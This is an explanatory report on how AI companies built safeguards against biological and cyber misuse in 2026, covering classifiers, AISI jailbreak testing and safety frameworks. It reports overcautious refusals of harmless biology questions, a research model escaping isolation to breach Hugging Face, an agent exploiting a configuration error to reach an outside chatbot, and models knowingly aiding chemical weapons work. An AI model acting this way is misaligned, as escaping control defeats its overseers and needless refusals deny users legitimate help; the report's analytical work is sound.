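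Biologists and others complained about the restrictions. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, the blogger Cremieux pointed out that they blocked questions about undergraduate coursework and people's own health, and argued that similar restrictions on every future model would hold back the discovery of new treatments. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that the company had made its safeguards too stringent.

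In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed constitution, which reduced the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. It still doesn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional researchers therefore cannot yet use it for their work. Researchers can apply to a verification programme that loosens the safeguards for them on some of the company's other models.

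Most models are not this strict. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question in its test, and even the most cautious model answered 75%. SecureBio is a research group that has also advised Anthropic and tested models for OpenAI. However, the models that were best at refusing dangerous questions also refused more harmless ones, usually those closest to dangerous knowledge. These refusals therefore mainly affect people whose work resembles an attacker's, such as vaccine researchers who have to grow the virus they want to protect against.

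OpenAI also accepted false positives so that its slower classifier would catch as many dangerous answers as possible. In the difficult test, more than a third of the answers that classifier flagged were harmless. That share could be lower or higher in real use, because ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases but also far fewer dangerous ones.

### Why the companies did it

The people who run these companies may simply believe that the danger is real. Delaney and colleagues noted that a wish to reduce large-scale risks helped motivate the founders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the dangers of AI in early 2026. Belief is a good explanation for why Anthropic, when it launched Fable 5, turned away customers in a field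 that it considers AI's greatest opportunity to do good. But it can't be the whole explanation across the industry. xAI had a safety team of two or three people and few scruples about sexual images, yet it also trained its models to refuse help with biological weapons.

Earlier promises help to explain the timing. Both companies had published safety frameworks, so releasing a model near the threshold without the required safeguards would have been a public breach. Such a promise can partly make up for the invisibility of rare misuse, because journalists can see when a company breaks its word even though nobody can see an attack that a safeguard prevented. Still, Anthropic had decided to protect its next model before testing whether its promise applied, and the risk of a public breach doesn't explain why anyone wanted the promise in the first place.

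Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also let two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), attack its safeguards. AISI had access to the monitoring model's private reasoning and to OpenAI's written rules, which made its job easier than a real attacker's. Over four rounds it found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed them all. By the end of 2025, AISI's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities. Government attention probably did more to strengthen the safeguards than to create them, since the companies had invited it. It also gave the companies' managers something to measure, since they can't count attacks that never happen.

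The most cynical explanation for these safeguards is marketing, since a company that warns that its model might help build a biological weapon is also advertising that the model is powerful. One critic quoted by The Register called Anthropic's strictness a "big bet on their brand" that people would trust the company enough to put up with refusals. But a company that wanted only publicity would just need its safeguards to sound impressive, and AISI's tests show that some safeguards became much harder to defeat. AISI doesn't name the companies in its published comparisons, so the best performers can't easily use the results to win customers.

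The companies also have a commercial interest in biology. NTI reports that Anthropic bought a drug discovery start-up and OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life scientists, to vetted customers including Amgen and Moderna. A company in this market wants to avoid both a disaster and a classifier that blocks its customers' research. Vetting lets it sell its most useful biological tools to large drug firms while keeping strict safeguards for everyone else.

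Self-interest alone might be enough to motivate a company to adopt these safeguards. In the invented example, the safeguard against catastrophe was worth $400 million a year to the company if investigators could trace the attack to its model. A classifier that adds about 1% to computing costs could easily cost less than that. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, but none of them is embarrassment over biological misuse that has already happened.

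### How long experts need to defeat them

The best independent evidence about the strength of these safeguards comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its staff posed as attackers and recorded how much expert time they needed to develop a universal jailbreak. They succeeded against every system they tested, but the time varied enormously:

| What AISI compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
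|---|---|---|
| Biological requests, two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (earlier model) | over 7 hours (later model) |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Biological requests, two companies' recent models | 30 minutes | more than ten times as long |
| A model with published weights and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes (published) | 5 hours (closed) |

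The first comparison shows about a fortyfold increase. Since AISI didn't name the models, part of the increase may reflect a difference between two companies rather than progress by one. The second comparison is more relevant to the claim about incentives because it covers one model from one company. That model's safeguards lasted thirty times as long against biological misuse as against the other kind of misuse.

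If companies protected people better against everyday abuse than against biological weapons, AISI should have found the opposite result. But AISI did not specify the non-biological requests, which might have concerned everyday abuse, such as scams or harassment, or another serious crime. The comparison therefore shows that safeguards against biological misuse were unusually strong, but not exactly how strong the safeguards against everyday abuse were.

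The time experts need to develop an attack is also an imperfect measure of safety. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop a similar attack, but someone else might develop one and publish it. AISI's measure also covers only whether the model complied, not whether its answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

OpenAI tried to measure the danger to novices more directly. It gave people with scientific backgrounds outside biology questions about how to produce two dangerous biological agents. They averaged 45% on the first and 38% on the second using only ordinary internet searches, and 51% and 37% when they could also use ChatGPT agent. The experiment could reliably detect only a large benefit, and an hour-long quiz is a poor test of what someone could achieve with months of effort. Still, the results give some reassurance that novices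 couldn't easily get dangerous help.

In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, so the hours experts need to find a jailbreak may no longer be a good guide to how much protection a company provides. According to NTI, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, SecureBio said it was uncertain how well the model's biological safeguards would resist attempts to bypass them.

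Safeguards against other kinds of misuse may be catching up with those against biological weapons. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. That is much longer than the ten minutes in the earlier non-biological test, though the models and probably the requests were different. Hacking can also cause catastrophic damage, so the change would fit a policy of defending against the worst harms first.

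Safeguards can have gaps even against weapons. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons. In February 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where the models operated a computer.

### Why biology may be easier to defend

AISI points out that a category with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the company can block more requests without hindering honest users. A safeguard that lasts thirty times as long therefore did not necessarily cost thirty times as much.

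Suppose one user in 200 asks about pathogens, while one in five asks for help with persuasive emails. A filter that wrongly blocks a tenth of the harmless users asking about its subject will annoy 0.05% of all users if it covers pathogens, and 2% if it covers emails. The numbers are invented, but a company in this position could care equally about biological weapons and fraud and still defend much better against biological weapons, because doing so annoys fewer users. Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that this advantage ends when filters block ordinary questions about health and coursework as well as questions about dangerous research. Once the company did this, it heard from many more unhappy users.

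A strong safeguard against misuse in one field may give no protection in others. Some companies add a classifier that detects only biological misuse, so protection against all other misuse depends on the model's ordinary training.

AISI nevertheless attributes most of the differences between systems to how much effort and resources companies put into developing, testing and deploying their defences. It found little sign that more capable models are automatically safer. Models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. AISI drew on its experience with the companies, not their financial accounts, and its findings don't show what any company spent on biology. But they make it unlikely that the strongest biological safeguards were merely a by-product of better technology.

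### Weaker companies and open models

Not every company made the effort. In AISI's comparison of two companies, a biological jailbreak defeated a recent model from one of them in half an hour. Refusal rates also varied widely in the test by Wintermute and colleagues. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough, so strong safeguards at Anthropic or OpenAI do much less good if a competitor offers similar help with fewer obstacles.

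Models with published weights are even harder to defend, because users can remove most of the safeguards. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can't fix the copies people already have. The developer also has no logs of what users asked, so an attack is harder to trace to its model, which weakens its financial reason to prevent one.

One promising approach is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open models for working with proteins and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily last if someone trained the model further.

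According to figures cited in AISI's 2025 report, open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The safeguards on closed models may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by only months. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", a term it borrows from Toner. Governments and others would have to use that time to build defences outside the models, because the companies' classifiers will not protect anyone from an open model that has caught up.

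### Where these defences came from

Anthropic has since encountered what may be real cases. In September 2026, it reported that it had blocked biological research that might have contributed to a weapon in five cases, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company did not name the researchers or their countries, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

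These people were scientists, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's older models were mostly aimed at keeping novices from recreating known weapons. It says those models were far from capable of meaningfully helping an expert with dangerous research. None of the biological cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models.

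The researchers attracted suspicion partly because they had disguised their location to get round Anthropic's ban on users from certain countries and had tried to hide the purpose of their work. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, the combination of sensitive research and concealment led the company to close the accounts. Investigators who look for scammers and propagandists also watch for disguised locations and linked accounts, so experience with more common abuse may have helped here, though only with detection. OpenAI's monitoring made this kind of carry-over plausible.

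Anthropic and OpenAI developed their classifiers by asking experts how a biological attack might happen, testing whether their models could help, and paying people to try to break the defences. Neither company first needed experience blocking millions of scam emails. Anthropic started with biological weapons and now uses similar classifiers against hacking, so if anything the method spread in the opposite direction. The biological safeguards are good evidence that companies can take catastrophic misuse seriously before it causes a scandal, but they don't support the inoculation argument, because the companies built them by preparing for the catastrophe itself.

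## Safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2026

The claim about incentives depends on the risk of catastrophic misuse staying out of the news until the misuse happens. This is mostly true of biological weapons, but in 2026 the hacking abilities of a few AI models made headlines and alarmed governments before anyone had used them to cause a disaster.

Cyberattacks also have no clear line between the minor and the catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime may cost the world about $500 billion a year. That is five times the damage at which a single event would count as catastrophic, but it is spread over a great many attacks. The fear is that AI will help someone do comparable damage all at once, such as by attacking power grids or banks.

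### Anthropic restricts Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

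Anthropic withheld the model from the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

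Meanwhile, Anthropic worked on safeguards that would let it sell a model of this class to everyone. On 9 June it released the result, Claude Fable 5, described in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5's classifiers pass suspicious requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user when this happens. Vetted defenders could use Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

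Passing requests to a weaker model makes false positives less disruptive. A programmer whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one, so Anthropic can make the classifier strict while annoying customers less. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to the weaker model. In a bounty programme, outsiders attacked the classifiers for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief test.

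Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to its strongest models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. Like OpenAI's logs, these records could help against almost any kind of misuse.

### OpenAI slows down

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that an unfinished model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. None of OpenAI's earlier models had rated above "High". The company paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

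By the time of the warning, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had got into real organisations' systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted that run on 28 August and confirms the Critical rating. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

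The public version of GPT-6 Astra helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but it blocks requests to create exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws (Android Central, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*). OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more when an account looks risky. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts designed to defeat earlier models (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). But the tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public version.

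### What the companies gave up

Both companies paid for these measures, though in different ways:

| Cost | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nine weeks from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Fable 5 | 27 days from the warning about Astra to its release, and a two-week pause in some training |
| Access | Only vetted organisations can use the full hacking abilities | At first, only a small group of testers could use the advanced hacking abilities |
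| Computing | Up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview | Monitoring that takes about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors |

OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay is. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

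Anthropic's free credits probably cost it less than $100 million. It set the later price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) read and $125 per million written, but by June it was selling a model at least as good for 60% less. It also donated $4 million to open-source software organisations.

OpenAI's monitoring costs much more than the biological classifiers, which may add only about 1% to computing costs. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). However, the 20% pays for watching OpenAI's models for unauthorised actions during training and testing, so it is mainly a precaution against the models' own actions. Only the remaining measures protect against misuse by customers.

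### Why they did it

OpenAI paused training after an embarrassing incident of its own in July, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked the two. OpenAI said it slowed down because of the incident and Astra's test results. The pause fits the claim that companies respond to harm people can trace to them.

The safeguards against misuse, by contrast, began before the summer's incidents. OpenAI had strengthened them with each launch since February, when it first treated a model as highly capable at hacking, and Astra played no part in the July incident. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April. Both companies acted mainly on their test results, as they had with biology.

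Fear of future blame may still have influenced Anthropic. According to ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*, a Chinese-backed group had used Claude to carry out 80–90% of the work in a series of hacking operations. Anthropic's records could help investigators trace a much larger attack to the company. Anthropic had also publicly warned that Mythos was dangerous, so a careless release would have looked far worse. The prospect of blame can therefore give a company a reason to guard against a catastrophe before one happens.

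Government pressure explains OpenAI's delay of Astra in August better than it explains Anthropic's restriction of Mythos in April. Anthropic had been talking to American officials about Mythos, but it restricted the model and built Fable 5's safeguards before an export-control order temporarily cut off customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. OpenAI had seen this happen by the time it told the White House that it would delay Astra, though a White House official told Axios that the delay was voluntary. Members of Congress were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, so even a voluntary delay could have been an attempt to avoid a compulsory one.

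The remaining motive is money. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of using fear to promote Mythos (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Four months later, OpenAI issued its own warning about Astra, and three days later it expanded Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported real demand, describing major companies and governments as "clamoring" for such models so that they could see what attackers would soon be able to do.

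This market makes hacking unusual among the kinds of misuse considered so far. The likely victims of a large cyberattack include banks and software companies, which are also valuable customers for AI. They want the public version of a model to be safe and will pay for a more powerful version to defend themselves. Victims of sexual deepfakes or phone scams have much less to offer an AI company.

But defenders also want fewer refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of the advanced hacking requests in a company test, compared with 1.5% for the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier cyber model had completed 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals. Anthropic has also expanded its programme, which has offered qualifying professionals three levels of access since October. For these users,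 safety depends mostly on how well the company vets them and keeps others out of their accounts. OpenAI therefore began requiring individual Daybreak users in September to confirm their identity at login with a physical security key.

The cynical view also does not easily explain why Anthropic held Mythos back, since a company that wanted only revenue could have sold it to everyone in April. Cynics can reply by asking why Anthropic released Fable 5 if Mythos was so dangerous, a question that Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* takes up. Anthropic points to its classifiers, which let it sell most of the model's abilities without the most dangerous ones. Commercial pressure and concern about misuse both favour that compromise.

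### How large the danger was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, distinguishing between finding a flaw and building an exploit for it. It combined about 15 tests, most of them on exploits, into a single index and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

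The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's credits had paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms.

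Epoch AI concluded that Mythos' main advantages at finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws mattered. This can save defenders a lot of work. A user quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said that the model needed less detailed instructions than its predecessors, so less skilled people could use it. Anthropic's warning was therefore partly a matter of emphasis, but it had a real basis.

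In late September, Martin reported that software makers had been patching their programs at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in attacks. By November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order tells American agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI.

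These attacks don't show that the safeguards on Fable 5 or Astra failed. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking software that runs on cheap open models or on access that criminals resell illegally. An AI company can look for resellers among its customers, but it can't restrict another developer's open model. Lawfare cites an evaluation of one such model, China's Kimi 2.5, which compared well on structured hacking tasks with American models released about two months earlier. It was worse at finding and exploiting new flaws, so restrictions on the strongest closed models may still delay the most dangerous attacks.

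### Why patches carry over

Hacking is the best case for the inoculation argument because ordinary and severe attacks use many of the same methods. A gang that wants to extort a hospital and a government that wants to disable a power station may both get in through an old software flaw or a stolen password. Repairing the flaw stops both, whereas scams and biological attacks share no such defence. A patch for a widely used program also protects everyone who installs it.

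The FBI observed that attackers who use AI quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to take control of a whole system. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it had seen was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. It also expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. If so, fixing the flaws that criminals exploit now would also remove some of the openings for a much worse attack later.

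AI may also be narrowing the gap between common criminals and more serious attackers. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarises evidence from Anthropic that unskilled attackers can now work at the technical level of far more capable ones. If so, practice against common criminals would prepare defenders for serious attackers better than it used to.

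Some advice goes out of date quickly, however. The FBI published a long list of internet addresses that attackers had used, but warned that harmless users might later receive the same addresses. It also advised defenders to look for the word "artex", which comes from the name of a popular hacking tool, but an attacker can easily remove that word. Current tools are easy to spot on a network, but the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier. Other advice should last longer, such as disabling stolen passwords automatically and replacing permanent access keys with short-lived ones that permit only a specific task.

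Experience with ordinary attacks also prepares defenders poorly for undiscovered flaws. In OpenAI's tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. Defenders can't patch a flaw before someone finds it, but they can limit what an intruder can reach, which helps against known flaws too.

The weaker premise of the inoculation argument is that frequent attacks lead organisations to build defences. Organisations have dealt with hackers for decades, yet the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that AI was now exposing weaknesses they had previously tolerated. NCSC's *Cyber chief* attributes these weaknesses to "tech on the cheap". Many organisations evidently found it cheaper to live with a flaw than to fix it, so frequent attacks did not produce the predicted defences. Organisations also now have less time to fix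 flaws. After two AI models solved AISI's hardest simulated attack, the NCSC advised organisations in December to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

A capability test alarmed Anthropic and led Project Glasswing's partners to start looking for flaws about five months before the NCSC saw attacks rise. This is much closer to Toner's adaptation buffer than to learning from minor misuse. The patches will protect people against common criminals as well as hostile governments, so in this case the defences against ordinary attacks came partly from preparing for severe ones.

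## Voluntary safety frameworks at AI companies

Before it built Astra, OpenAI had defined a "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, which requires strong safeguards for a Critical model even during development. A framework like this could correct the incentives to focus on visible abuse, but only if the company follows it even when that becomes expensive. It commits the company to act on a worrying test result before there are victims or bad publicity.

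### From test to safeguard

In most frameworks, a company promises to have certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). Anthropic introduced the protections for one of these levels, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could create new ones. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

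OpenAI's evaluation of Astra is an example of this process. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI made a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. After experts had also tested the model, OpenAI rated it Critical, which required safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model itself.

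Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A group of senior safety staff makes recommendations, but the company's leaders make the final decision. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the structure of the 2025 version more sensible than before, but objected that it doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

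Even a loose framework can give managers something to measure, such as whether a classifier is ready by launch. Anthropic (2026) says its policy had this effect and that the need to meet the ASL-3 standard led staff to develop more accurate classifiers. This is the company's own account, but the classifiers were ready in time for Opus 4.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, at what point it would consider them intolerable, and how it would keep them below that point. The companies also promised not to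 develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

The companies chose their own thresholds for that last promise and faced no penalty for breaking it. A company could also comply by choosing a threshold that its models were unlikely to reach soon. The commitments barely addressed everyday abuse, though the signatories did promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

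*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, counts 12 companies with frameworks of this kind. At least eight of the 20 signatories of the Seoul commitments had therefore published nothing comparable by March 2026. Moonshot AI, which makes the open Kimi models, did not sign the commitments.

### OpenAI makes room for its rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that a risk be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy before the company includes it. Three categories met these criteria in April 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can speed up its own improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons did not yet qualify, and OpenAI put them on a list for further research.

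Most everyday abuse doesn't meet these criteria. Telephone scams, for example, are old, each one does limited harm, and a bank can sometimes recover the money. The criteria thus counteract the tendency to focus on frequent abuse, but they introduce a different bias by requiring that a risk be measurable. A danger that nobody yet knows how to test for can't trigger any safeguards, however severe it might be.

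OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and the investigations of influence operations described in its threat reports. This makes practical sense because those investigators know the subject. But under this framework, a model's score on a persuasion test no longer determines whether OpenAI can release it. The company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the law, does include harmful manipulation among its risk tiers.

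The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's.

The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% if every capable model has good safeguards, and 1% if even one doesn't, because attackers will use that one. The first company to release an unprotected model raises the chance to 1%. Every later company that does the same can truthfully claim that it has not increased the risk, even though the chance of an attack remains ten times what it would be if they all used safeguards. In reality, a second unprotected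 model would probably add some risk, since it might be more capable or easier to obtain, but the example shows how a rule that is reasonable for one company can let a whole industry relax its standards.

### The rewrite OpenAI announced

In July 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Conditional promises take effect only after someone notices that a model is dangerous. The incident also exposed a gap in the framework, which mainly required safeguards for a High model at release, because OpenAI never intended to release this one.

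On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover both training and deployment. It gave the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for its broader changes to safety. A public incident therefore helped prompt a major overhaul of a framework meant to make the company act before anything goes wrong.

The new version does not seem to have appeared by early December. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, and said the company was still working on a framework for such practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, explains what the company does at each stage between training and release.

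OpenAI's practices are already stricter in some respects than the 2025 framework. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Staff who use an unreleased model for ordinary work are subject to the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. OpenAI also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot.

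OpenAI can therefore be careful without a new framework. But it can change an unpublished practice more quietly than a published promise, so outsiders have less to hold it to until it publishes the revised framework.

It is also less certain who does the safety work. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that the leaders responsible for biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams handle the separate subjects. This arrangement could bring in more expertise, but it might also make it harder for any one group to argue for delaying a launch.

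### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) presented itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. Anthropic now distinguishes between what it will do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do:

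| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that fall short | An implied promise to pause | No promise to pause |
| Biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections | At least ASL-3 protections, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of a model by a hostile state | Stronger security at a later level | A recommendation for the industry |
| Plans for stronger safeguards | Broad standards for later levels | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |
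| Reports | Mostly about particular models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but by the time each one finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic could not use such ambiguous evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

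The second reason is that governments had acted slowly, and the third is that Anthropic doubted it could meet its future requirements alone. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines these difficulties to argue that if one careful developer stops while its competitors continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards will set the pace of development. The careful developer will also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument also serves Anthropic's financial interests, since the company would lose a lot of money by pausing, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

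Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that any model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A promise meant to counteract commercial pressure can therefore shift that pressure onto the company's judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic resisted this pressure when it added protections to Opus 4 without being sure they were required, but those protections were affordable.

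In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Thezvi also described flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility helps a company that wants to be careful, but a less careful company could operate under the same policy without visibly breaking it.

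Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have alarmed governments far more than a report concluding that the risk was too high. But they became more positive after examining the details. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep.

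They still worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is "highly capable" (roughly, able to do the work of a top research team) and Anthropic has removed significant parts of the report. No model met the capability standard in February, though Anthropic was already running trial reviews.

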